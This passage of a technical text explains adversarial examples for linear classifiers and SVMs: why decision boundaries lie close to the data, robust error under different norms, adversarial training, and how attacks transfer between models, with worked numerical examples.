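| Angle between w and the signal | No attack | Strong adversarial examples | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.003% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 10° | 0.004% | 4% | 96% |
| 20° | 0.009% | 23% | 97% |
| 30° | 0.03% | 64% | 99% |

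We can learn little about the classifier's quality from the last column, because its perturbations are longer than the distance from a class's centre to the midpoint and can carry a typical point well into the other class. The strong-adversarial column is more informative. It shows a problem that a test of ordinary accuracy would miss, since the classifier still gets more than 99.9% of unaltered points right at 30 degrees. As the number of features d grows, the angle must shrink faster than 1/√d for the strong-adversarial error to approach the best possible value.

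Shi and Ding trained linear support vector machines on 4,000 points from this model and found that their formulas matched the measured rates closely. With μ = 2, the trained classifiers were fairly accurate but vulnerable to strong adversarial examples. Setting all but the ten largest weights to zero brought the strong-adversarial error close to the best possible when only one feature carried the signal, but not when the same signal was spread evenly over all 361 features. The two data sets are identical up to a rotation, so the first result came from a correct guess about where the signal was.

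For real images, the total size of a perturbation is not enough to tell whether it changes the true class. Shi and Ding compare two altered versions of a handwritten 1, both about 2.3 from the original in ℓ2. An attack produced the first, and a neural network misclassifies it. They drew the second by hand, and a person would no longer read it as a 1. A network that labelled everything within that distance as a 1 would be wrong about the second image. They conclude that resistance to strong adversarial examples is the better goal. However, nobody can write down the signal direction for photographs, and their proposal for extending the definition needs the probability of each class at every input.

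### The argument from dimension

These results show how much damage badly aligned weights can do, but not why training would produce weights that are easy to attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, which is that small changes to many features add up under an ℓ∞ budget. If a classifier has n weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features.

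"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test in which logistic regression told handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The classifier got 1.6% of the original images wrong. It got 99% wrong after every pixel was shifted by 0.25 toward the wrong class, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

By the criterion, this means 99% of the images were either already misclassified or less than 0.25 from the boundary in ℓ∞. This is clear evidence that a linear classifier can be easy to fool, and it refuted the idea that only highly non-linear models are. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the test used a single image size and a change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see.

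The formula εmn also gives only the push, while the criterion compares the push with the margin, which may grow with n as well. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score also grows in proportion to n, so its ratio to the push stays constant.

Copying features shows the effect exactly. Suppose each feature of the running example appears four times, with each copy given a quarter of the original weight. There are now 12 features, but the score is still 4 and the absolute weights still sum to 5, so the ℓ∞ distance remains 0.8. The ℓ2 distance doubles to 2.67, because an attacker has to change all four copies of a feature to shift the score as much as changing the original did.

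If the n features instead vary independently around zero with standard deviation σ, the typical score grows only like mσ√n, because positive and negative terms partly cancel, while the push still grows like mn. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01σ and weights of equal size, an attacker can flip the predictions for 8% of points when there are 100 features and 68% when there are 10,000. If the new features also carry information about the class, the average margin may grow in proportion to n, which would again remove the advantage that the attacker gains from added features.

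Tanay and Griffin tested the case of redundant features. They enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155, respectively, so having fifty times as many features made almost no difference to how visible the attack was.

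Tanay and Griffin also constructed images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separated the classes perfectly and put almost all its weight on the right half. Moving an image from the black class along the weight vector turns its right half grey at the boundary and then white, at which point it is a real member of the other class. Tanay and Griffin say that this classifier has no adversarial examples. Fooling perturbations do exist by the fixed-label criterion, but they must change the right half by more than 0.5 per pixel, and the altered image is no longer a clear member of its old class. A linear model with 10,000 features therefore does not necessarily have fooling perturbations that a person would overlook.

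### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. They measure the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. Its weight vector points along the line between the two class averages. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study.

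This angle has a direct link to the distance. The score is linear, so the average score of a class is the score of its average point. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the average signed distance of each class from it is

(half the distance between the averages) × cos(deviation angle),

where misclassified points count as negative. An angle of zero gives the largest value, and at 60 degrees half of it is left.

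A classifier can lose most of this distance without losing accuracy. In the running example, suppose the second feature equals 1 in every available input. Changing its weight from −1 to −20 and the bias from −1 to 18 leaves the score of every such input unchanged. The example point still has a margin of 4, but the length of w rises from 3 to 20.2, so the distance falls from 1.33 to 0.20.

After the tilt, the best perturbation is (−0.02, 0.20, −0.02), which lowers the true score by only 0.04. It is much smaller than the earlier attack and no longer changes the true class. No test on ordinary data could detect the tilt, because the data never vary in the direction that the attacker uses.

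If the data vary only slightly in a direction, tilting the boundary towards it changes only a few labels. Tanay and Griffin give an example with Gaussian data in which the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but it shrinks typical distances to the boundary to about a sixth of what they were.

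To test whether training produces such tilts, they varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, and measured the angle. They did this for the 3s and 7s, and for the half-noise images after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. The last column below follows from the cosine formula, assuming the boundary passes midway between the class averages.

| Classifier | Deviation angle | Average distance, as a share of the maximum |
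|---|---|---|
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4° | 99.7% |
| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 83° | 13% |
| Half-noise images, regularised | 3° | 99.9% |
| Half-noise images, not regularised | 87° | 5% |

For the 3s and 7s, the test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. With weaker regularisation, the classifier fitted the training data almost perfectly but made more mistakes on new images, and its weights shifted towards directions in which the data hardly vary. The unregularised classifier for the half-noise images fitted even the pure-noise images in its training set, and barely visible perturbations fooled it.

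Tanay and Griffin conclude that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, that is, of fitting accidents of the training data. One of their own results doesn't match this conclusion well. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the test error on the 3s and 7s was only 1.2%, so by the usual measure the classifier had not overfitted. But its deviation angle in the original pixel space was about 86 degrees, and an attacker could change the label by altering pixels at the edge of the image that were not part of the digit. Rescaling had made rarely used pixels look as important as the others, and the penalty on the weights no longer matched the size of a change in the image.

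Some tilts also improve accuracy. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with standard deviation 1 in each. A second, independent feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with standard deviation 0.01. The nearest-centroid classifier relies mostly on the first feature and misclassifies about 16% of points. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second and misclassifies almost none, but its deviation angle is 84 degrees and points are on average about a tenth as far from its boundary. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge such cases and treat them separately from tilts that don't improve accuracy.

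The nearest-centroid direction is therefore not always the true one, though it matches the signal direction in Shi and Ding's model, where the classes are round clouds of equal size. In general, a large deviation angle shows that small perturbations can cross the boundary. The angle between w and the true weights determines whether they can do so without changing the true score.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

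The two explanations make different predictions when only the number of features or only the tilt changes. The regularisation experiments change the tilt and keep the number of features fixed. For the half-noise images, the average distance differs by a factor of about 21 between two linear classifiers with 10,000 features each, so the number of features cannot account for the difference.

Enlarging the digits increases the number of features but barely changes the direction of the weights relative to the classes. Vulnerability per pixel stayed the same, which is evidence against dimension as a general cause of vulnerability. But interpolated pixels are nearly copies of their neighbours, so the experiment tests only the kind of increase in dimension for which the argument from dimension is weakest.

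When the added features are independent, the Gaussian formula applies. Vilucchio and colleagues scale the inputs so that their typical length is 1 for any number of features. Suppose the angle between the model's weights and the true ones is fixed at 60 degrees and the ℓ2 budget is a tenth of the input's length. The formula then gives a consistent attack for 22% of points with 10 features, 61% with 100 and 99.4% with 1,000. Because the angle is fixed, it cannot explain the increase.

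The share depends on dimension here because of how the budget is chosen. If the attacker's ℓ2 budget is instead one standard deviation of a single feature, the share is 61% for any number of features. An ℓ∞ budget behaves like the first case, because the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Part of the dispute is therefore about which perturbations count as equally small in images of different sizes.

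The same formula supports part of the tilting explanation. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the score, which is smaller when the unshared part of w lies in directions where the data hardly vary. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two models with equally large unshared parts, one in high-variance directions and one in low-variance directions, and prove that the second is more vulnerable. With 1,024 features, a correlation of 0.5 between the model's weights and the true ones, and variances that fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the difference has the same effect as a 26% larger budget. This effect is modest compared with the regularisation results, partly because the comparison keeps the angle to the true weights fixed, whereas weaker regularisation also increases the tilt.

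Tanay and Griffin accept another role for dimension. A tilt can explain why the boundary is so close to the data, but a classifier with such a boundary can still pass a noise test because random noise must be about √d times as large as a well-aimed step to cross it.

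## Measuring and improving robustness over a whole data set

A tester usually wants to know what share of a data set an attacker could get misclassified using perturbations up to a given size. For a linear classifier, the tester can find this by computing one score per point and sorting the scores, without constructing any attacks. The same calculation, done in reverse, shows how to train a classifier that is harder to fool.

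### Robust error from a sorted list

Dividing each point's margin by the dual norm of w gives its signed distance, which equals ζ at correctly classified points and is negative at misclassified ones. The robust error at a budget ε is the share of points whose signed distance is below ε, so a tester who sorts the distances can read off the error at any budget. At a budget of zero, this is the ordinary error rate.

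Suppose the example classifier, with w = (2, −1, 2), gives ten points the margins −2, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 13.

| Budget ε | Robust error, ℓ2 | Robust error, ℓ∞ | Robust error, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 30% |

The margins need to be sorted only once for all three norms, because each norm divides the same margins by a different constant (3, 5 and 2). Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the norm, because one classifier's weights may be larger than the other's in one dual norm and smaller in another.

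The figures are exact because the distance ζ determines whether an attack within ε exists. Hölder's inequality rules out every attack on a point with ζ above ε, and the formula for the smallest perturbation gives an attack on every point with ζ below ε. With a neural network, failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, so the robust error measured by searching for attacks is only a lower bound.

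If the features have permitted ranges, the robust error computed from the sorted list can be too high but never too low, because the ranges only restrict the attacker. The figures are exact only for the points in the list. As an estimate for new data, a robust error of 16% on 1,000 test points has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### The average distance and the smallest distance

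The smallest distance from any point to the decision boundary is the largest perturbation budget at which every point is safe. The average distance is how far an attacker has to move a point on average. Fawzi and colleagues point out that support vector machines traditionally use the smallest distance over the training points, not the average.

Suppose one classifier puts all of 1,000 points at distance 1 from its boundary, while another puts 990 points at distance 3 and ten at 0.01. The second has a larger average distance, 2.97, but a smaller minimum. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the robust error is 0% for the first classifier and 1% for the second. At a budget of 2, it is 100% for the first and still 1% for the second. Neither the average nor the minimum distance is enough to determine which classifier is better at a particular attacker's budget.

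If misclassified points count as having distance zero, the average distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) over all budgets. For the ten points above, that area is 1.8 in ℓ2. Because the area covers all budgets, the average includes accuracy at budgets that no realistic attacker would have, or that would change the true class.

Fawzi and colleagues judge whether the average distance to a classifier's boundary is small by comparing it with the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the other class. For the handwritten 4s and 5s, the average distance to the other class was 0.72, nine times the average distance to the linear classifier's boundary, which was 0.08.

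### A formula for Gaussian classes

When each class follows a Gaussian distribution, a formula replaces the list. Suppose the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. Take a classifier without a bias. For both classes, the margin y w·x is Gaussian with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. An attacker with budget ε can lower every margin by ε‖w‖*, so the classifier gets a point wrong when its original margin is below that amount. The probability is

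robust error = Φ((ε‖w‖* − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw)).

Let Σ be the identity matrix (independent features with variance 1), let w = μ, and let μ have length 2. The error without an attack is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, it is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. At a budget of 2, the attacker can move each class's centre onto the boundary, and the error reaches 50%.

A bias b raises the margins of one class and lowers those of the other. The numerator becomes ε‖w‖* − w·μ − b for the class with label +1 and ε‖w‖* − w·μ + b for the class with label −1. The overall robust error is the average of the two classes' robust errors, weighted by each class's share of the data.

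### Which weights suit which budget

The best weights depend on the attacker because of the dual norm in the numerator. Among weight vectors of ℓ2 length 1 with d features, the ℓ1 norm is smallest, at 1, when a single weight is nonzero, and largest, at √d, when all weights are equal in size. The ℓ∞ norm instead falls from 1 to 1/√d as the weights become equal in size. Sparse weights therefore limit the damage from an ℓ∞ budget, while evenly spread weights limit the damage from an ℓ1 budget, the kind assumed in the malware studies.

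No weight vector can do both, because

‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖w‖∞.

At a fixed ℓ2 length, making one of the norms on the right small forces the other to be large.

The weights also have to pick up the difference between the classes, so the best choice depends on μ as well. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a 2019 theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that gives the optimum for two equally common Gaussian classes. Let z be the shift within the budget that brings μ closest to zero, with distance measured relative to the covariance. Among all classifiers, linear or not, the one with the lowest robust error is linear with weights

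w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

The attacker can move the two class centres to μ − z and −(μ − z), and these weights best distinguish the shifted classes.

When Σ is the identity, z is the point in the budget's ball nearest to μ. In ℓ2, z lies along μ, so the best direction is μ. In ℓ∞, the optimal weights are the entries of μ moved towards zero by ε, with any entry smaller than ε set to zero. In ℓ1, they are the entries of μ with any that exceed a common maximum size reduced to it. The table below applies this to μ = (2, 1, 0.5).

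| Weights | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 1 | ℓ1 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 0), best for ℓ∞ | 1.3% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| (2, 1, 0.5), best for ℓ2 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| (1, 1, 0.5), best for ℓ1 | 1.5% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 6.7% |

The differences are modest with three features but can be very large with many. Dan and colleagues compare two tasks under an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In the evenly spread task, every entry of μ is 6/√d. In the sparse task, μ is (6, 0, …, 0). Without an attack, the best error is about one in a billion for both. Under attack, it rises to 50% for the evenly spread task, because the attacker can cancel every entry of μ, but stays near one in a billion for the sparse task when d is large. An ℓ1 budget of 6 exactly reverses the two results. Sparse weights therefore help against an ℓ∞ attacker only if a few features carry enough of the signal.

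### What robustness costs in accuracy

In the table, the weights that are best under an ℓ2 attack are also best without one. This depends on the features having equal variance. For a general covariance matrix and an ℓ2 budget, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, writes the optimal rule as

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

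Here I is the identity matrix, and the budget must be smaller than the length of μ. The number τ is zero when there is no attack and rises with the budget. It acts like a ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared length of w. It adds the same amount to every feature's variance, so a feature with a very small variance no longer gets a very large weight.

In the earlier example of a tilt that improves accuracy, where one feature varies widely and the other hardly varies, the best weights without an attack are in the ratio 1 : 1,000. They give almost no errors, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 raises their error to practically 100%. The best weights for that budget are in the ratio 1 : 0.58, and their error is 20% under attack and 15% without one. More data would not remove this conflict between accuracy and robustness, because both rules already use the exact μ and Σ. The conflict disappears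 if Σμ is a multiple of μ, as when all features are independent and have the same variance.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when class sizes are unequal, no classifier minimises both the ordinary and the robust error, even if the variances are equal. For an ℓ2 budget ε and features of variance 1, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an optimal robust rule that has the same bias as the optimal ordinary rule but weights multiplied by max(0, 1 − ε/‖μ‖). Shrinking only the weights moves the boundary farther into the rarer class.

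Suppose 90% of points have label +1, μ has length 2 and the budget is 1. Compared with the ordinary rule, the robust rule lowers the error under attack from 8.7% to 7.0% but raises the error without an attack from 1.2% to 1.9%. It also raises the share of the rarer class that is open to attack from 33% to 54%. In a spam or malware filter, the rarer class may be the one that matters, so the robust rule could be the worse choice despite its lower overall error under attack.

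### Training on the worst case

In practice, nobody knows μ and Σ, and a learner chooses w and b by minimising a loss over training points. Common losses fall as the margin rises. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), and logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−margin)).

To train against an attacker, the learner minimises the largest loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause at each point. For a decreasing loss L, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most, and that reduction is ε‖w‖*. The worst-case loss at a point is therefore

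L(y f(x) − ε‖w‖*).

A ‖w‖* term inside the loss affects each point differently depending on its margin, whereas an ordinary penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖* outside the loss, where its effect is the same whatever the margins are. The point in the running example has a margin of 4. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its worst-case margin is 2.5 and its hinge loss is still zero. With a budget of 1.2, the worst-case margin falls to 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.6.

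The worst-case loss and an ordinary penalty proportional to the norm of w also respond differently to the scale of the weights. Multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies the worst-case margin by 10. With the logistic loss, this lowers the loss at correctly classified points farther than ε from the boundary and raises it at nearer ones. The ordinary penalty grows tenfold in either case.

### When a penalty is the same as robustness

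There is one setting in which the ordinary penalty and the worst case coincide exactly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker with one total budget c for the whole training set, who may divide it among the points in any way. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b,

worst-case total hinge loss = original total hinge loss + c‖w‖*.

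A support vector machine with this penalty is therefore identical to one trained against that attacker. The usual squared penalty gives the same classifiers once its strength is adjusted.

The proof uses the fact that lowering a margin by some amount raises the hinge loss by at most the same amount, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖* to the loss. At a misclassified point, the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls, and data that no linear classifier can separate always contain such a point. The attacker reaches the maximum by using the whole budget on that point.

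Take three points with margins of −1, 0.5 and 3, and let ‖w‖ be 3. Their hinge losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, a total of 2.5. An attacker with a shared ℓ2 budget of 1 can raise the total by 1 × 3, to 5.5, by spending it all on the misclassified point. Spending it on the third point would bring the total only to 3.5, because that point's loss stays at 0 until its margin falls below 1.

If each point has its own budget of 1, the total rises to 9.5. No single penalty on ‖w‖ reproduces this total for every set of margins. Robust error is defined by per-point budgets, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary support vector machine has a low robust error. Xu and colleagues consider per-point budgets too cautious when the disturbance is neutral noise, because such budgets allow a worst-case change to every point at once. For separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

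By this equivalence, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which tends to make them sparse, protects against an ℓ∞ attacker, and an ℓ2 penalty protects against an ℓ2 attacker. Xu and colleagues also argue that robustness explains why regularised support vector machines do well on new data. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set, and prove that with enough data nearly every test point can be paired with its own nearby training point with the same label.

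### The robust max-margin classifier

When the data are separable, many classifiers make no errors on them, and the max-margin classifier is the one whose smallest distance to the training points is largest. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, extend it to points with individual ℓ2 budgets εᵢ. Their robust max-margin classifier has no bias and solves

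minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖ for every i.

Dividing the condition by ‖w‖ gives ζᵢ − εᵢ ≥ 1/‖w‖. The classifier therefore maximises the smallest distance that remains after each attacker uses the full budget.

If every point has the same ℓ2 budget ε, subtracting ε from every distance does not change which direction is best. Salehi and Hassibi prove that, on separable data, training against this budget gives the ordinary max-margin classifier with its weights scaled up, so the boundary is the same. This solution exists only if ε is smaller than the smallest distance from a training point to that boundary.

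Unequal budgets change the boundary. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier with a bias must separate a negative point at −1, with a budget of 0, from a positive point at 3, with a budget of 1. The ordinary boundary is at 1, midway between the points. The attack can move the positive point to 2, so the robust boundary is at 0.5, which leaves 1.5 on each side.

Salehi and Hassibi also show that, for losses such as the logistic loss, gradient descent on the worst-case loss approaches this classifier's direction for almost every data set. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Convergence is logarithmically slow, and their demonstration ran for 10¹³ steps, so after a realistic training time the direction of the weights may still be some way from the limit.

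### Why alternating between attack and refit can fail

Another way to train is to alternate between attacking the current classifier and fitting a new one to the altered data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. In their setting, the features are independent within each class, each feature's mean has opposite signs in the two classes, and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε.

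Suppose a feature has mean 0.1 in the positive class and the attacker's budget is 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature in that class, and its mean becomes −0.2. Refitting the classifier then makes the weight zero or negative. If the weight is negative, the next attack raises the mean to 0.4, and refitting makes the weight zero or positive again. When many features have means within the budget and the penalty on the weights is strong enough, the weights keep oscillating.

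Minimising the worst-case loss directly avoids the problem. Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution gives zero weight to every feature whose mean is within the budget, as in the ℓ∞ row of the table above. On artificial data, the alternating method produced a classifier that classified every unaltered point correctly but misclassified every point under attack. The theorem applies when the learner refits completely between attacks. A learner who instead takes a small gradient step after each attack is in effect descending the worst-case loss.

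### The limit set by the class means

No training method can move the boundary far from the data if the class averages are close together. For two equally common classes and a classifier without a bias, Fawzi and colleagues prove that

average distance ≤ half the distance between the class means + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and every input has length at most M.

With no errors, the bound follows from the earlier cosine formula, since the cosine is at most 1. The second term is needed because the average counts a misclassified point's distance as positive instead of negative, which adds twice that distance, or at most 2M. This term makes the bound loose when errors are common. If the inputs have length 1, an error rate of 5% adds 0.1, which is more than the average distance for the 4s and 5s.

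For the earlier images of vertical and horizontal lines, let 2a be the difference in overall brightness per pixel between the two classes. With d pixels, the class means are 2a√d apart, so the bound limits the average distance from the images to the boundary of any error-free linear classifier to a√d. The brightness classifier reaches this limit exactly. For 2,500 pixels and a = 0.001, the distance is 0.05, and reducing a brings it arbitrarily close to zero while the error stays at zero.

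This limit comes from using a linear classifier, not from the task. For four-pixel images, Fawzi and colleagues give a classifier that uses products of pixels and whose output depends only on the direction of the line. It also makes no errors, and its average distance is 0.71 whatever the value of a.

### Learning with many features

A learner also has to estimate the best weights from limited data. For two Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from n examples and use them in the formula for the optimal rule. The resulting robust error exceeds the optimum by an amount proportional to d/n, and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

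A poor choice of loss can waste data. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies an ℓ2 attacker on inputs in which some features carry the signal and others are pure noise. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative worst-case margins and then falls linearly to 0 over a fixed window. The ideal classifier gives the noise features no weight, but one fitted to finite data gives them some by chance.

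Wang and colleagues compare the ramp fit with a simple estimate of the weights, which averages the inputs after multiplying each by its label. Only points within the window affect the slope of the ramp loss. If these make up a share p of the data, the accidental weights have at least 1/p times as much variance under the ramp fit as under the simple average. In one of their settings, the ratio was close to 30. The result assumes Gaussian data, a fixed number of features, many examples and noise features that vary no more than the signal features. With a wider window, the ramp fit can have the lower variance.

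Other work lets the number of features grow together with the number of examples. In this setting, Vilucchio and colleagues shrink the ℓ2 training budget in proportion to 1/√d for inputs of length 1, because otherwise the attacker could either flip every label or do almost nothing. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict the whole course of training on two Gaussian classes by stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step.

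Sabelli's most detailed results are for squared error on data from a single Gaussian class, so they concern predicting a number more than choosing a label. If the prediction is off by e, an attacker can raise the squared error to

(|e| + ε‖w‖)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

The last term is a ridge penalty, but the middle one depends on the current error. Sabelli shows that training behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a step size that both change during training. No constant step size guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the optimum, although such a step size exists for ordinary least squares without noise.

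Kumano asks whether a learner can avoid repeating robust training for each new task. The learner is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. It reads labelled examples of a new task and can then act as a linear classifier for it. Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer, trained against attacks on many tasks, approaches the optimal robust error on new tasks from unaltered examples alone. With ordinary training, it does not approach that error even with unlimited data, unless Σμ is a multiple of μ. The tasks must be Gaussian and may differ only by a rotation of the features.

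Kumano also tested larger, non-linear transformers on pairs of image classes that were not in their training data. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, training against attacks raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.4% to 67.0%.

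## Applying the test to several classifiers and to neural networks

An attacker may not know which classifier will receive the altered input, because the defender may keep the weights secret or switch between several classifiers. A perturbation made for one classifier transfers to another if it also fools the other. For linear classifiers, checking this takes one more dot product.

### Two linear classifiers

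Add a second classifier with weights (1, 2, 2) and bias −3. It gives the example point x = (2, 1, 1) a score of 3, and its weight vector has length 3, so the point is at distance 1 from its boundary. Write w₁ and w₂ for the two weight vectors, φ for the angle between them, and ζ₂ for the second distance. A step of length t along the first classifier's worst ℓ2 direction has a push of t‖w₂‖ cos φ against the second. It therefore fools the second classifier exactly when

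t cos φ > ζ₂.

Here w₁·w₂ = 4 and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 4/9. The step of 1.33 that reaches the first boundary lowers the second score only from 3 to 1.22, so it doesn't fool the second classifier. A step in the same direction fools both classifiers if it is longer than 2.25. A step against w₂ has to be longer than 3 to fool the first classifier. If the cosine were zero or negative, no step along one classifier's worst direction would fool the other.

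An attacker who knows both classifiers can find a perturbation much shorter than 2.25. Setting the two pushes to 4 and 3 and solving for the shortest perturbation gives −(24w₁ + 11w₂)/65, or about (−0.91, 0.03, −1.08). Its length is 1.41, only 6% more than is needed to fool the first classifier alone. If two linear classifiers are both right about a point, some perturbation fools both, unless either weight vector is zero or one is a negative multiple of the other.

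Perturbations chosen under other norms transfer differently. Along the best ℓ∞ direction for the first classifier, (−1, 1, −1), the second score falls by only 1 per unit, so the perturbation must grow from size 0.8 to more than 3 before it transfers. In ℓ1, (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2) work equally well against the first classifier, but (−2, 0, 0) leaves the second score at 1, while (0, 0, −2) lowers it to −1. An attacker who is unsure which classifier is in use therefore has a reason to prefer changing the third feature.

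### The maximum-margin direction

Classifiers trained on the same data usually have related weights. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that this alone creates a shared weakness. If a training set is linearly separable and w* is the weight vector of its max-margin classifier, then −y w* is a fooling direction at every training point for every linear classifier that separates the set.

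The proof uses a standard fact about w*, which is that

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

The second condition means that the positive and negative points have equal total weight. Up to scale, w* is therefore a weighted average of the positive points minus a weighted average of the negative ones. A classifier that separates the set scores every positive point higher than every negative point, so it also scores the first average higher than the second. Its weight vector w therefore has a positive dot product with w*, so a long enough step along −y w* fools it.

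The difference between any positive and any negative training point would work for the same reason. What the max-margin direction adds is a bound on the step's length. Let γ* be the smallest distance from a training point to the max-margin boundary, and γ the smallest distance to the other classifier's boundary. The two weighted averages are 2γ* apart, and they lie on opposite sides of the other boundary, each at least γ from it. So the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*, and at a point with distance ζ from the other boundary, a step is certain to succeed if its length exceeds

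ζ γ*/γ.

At the training point closest to the other boundary, ζ equals γ, and any step longer than γ* is enough. No single step size works for every separating classifier at every training point, although Charles and colleagues claim that one does. For example, with positive points at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1), the max-margin direction is vertical and γ* is 1. A classifier with weights (1, 0.01) and no bias also separates the three points. Moving (0, 1) down by just over 1 fools it, but (10, 1) has to move down by more than 1,001. Shrinking the second weight toward zero raises that distance without limit.

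Charles and colleagues extend the result to two classifiers without biases, each trained on its own n examples from the same source. They assume that each classifier's weight vector has length at most B, that inputs have length at most R, that the two training processes are independent, and that at least a share 1 − ρ of each classifier's training points have a margin of 1 or more. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is one direction, reversed for the negative class, that works against both classifiers on at least

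(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each training set. With ρ = 5%, BR = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 58% of the points. With n = 1,000 the expression is negative, so the theorem promises nothing. The proof also builds the direction from the points that both classifiers label correctly, so an attacker who knows neither classifier cannot compute it this way.

They also trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random images of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for one support vector machine often fooled the others, and perturbations made for the networks fooled support vector machines far more often than random perturbations did. But perturbations made for the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random ones did.

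A direction that fools every linear classifier can fail to fool a network. Suppose the positive points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and the negative point is (0, −1), so that the max-margin direction is again vertical. A network with two hidden units can compute |x₁| and assign the label +1 when |x₁| is at least 0.5. This network labels all three points correctly, but moving the negative point straight up never changes its label, because x₁ stays at 0.

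The direction from a negative training point to a positive one works better here. The inputs labelled −1 form a convex region in this network and in any two-layer network of the same type whose output weights are all zero or positive. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a ray in some direction stays inside such a region from one starting point, it stays inside from every starting point. A ray from the negative training point towards the positive one leaves the region, so a ray in that direction leaves it from any starting point. In the example, half of the step (1, 2) takes (0, −1) to (0.5, 0), where the label changes. Linear classifiers have convex regions on both sides, so this direction works against them too.

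These results limit what a defender can gain by switching models after an attack. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend this strategy in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose performance is close to the best. On a data set about repeat offending, they found that more diverse collections of decision trees kept higher accuracy under attack, because an attack on one tree often failed on another. The same diversity also revealed more about the training data. With linear models, switching helps against an attacker who targets the old model, as the first step of 1.33 shows, but it helps much less against one who expects the switch and targets a shared direction.

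### Ensembles that pick a member at random

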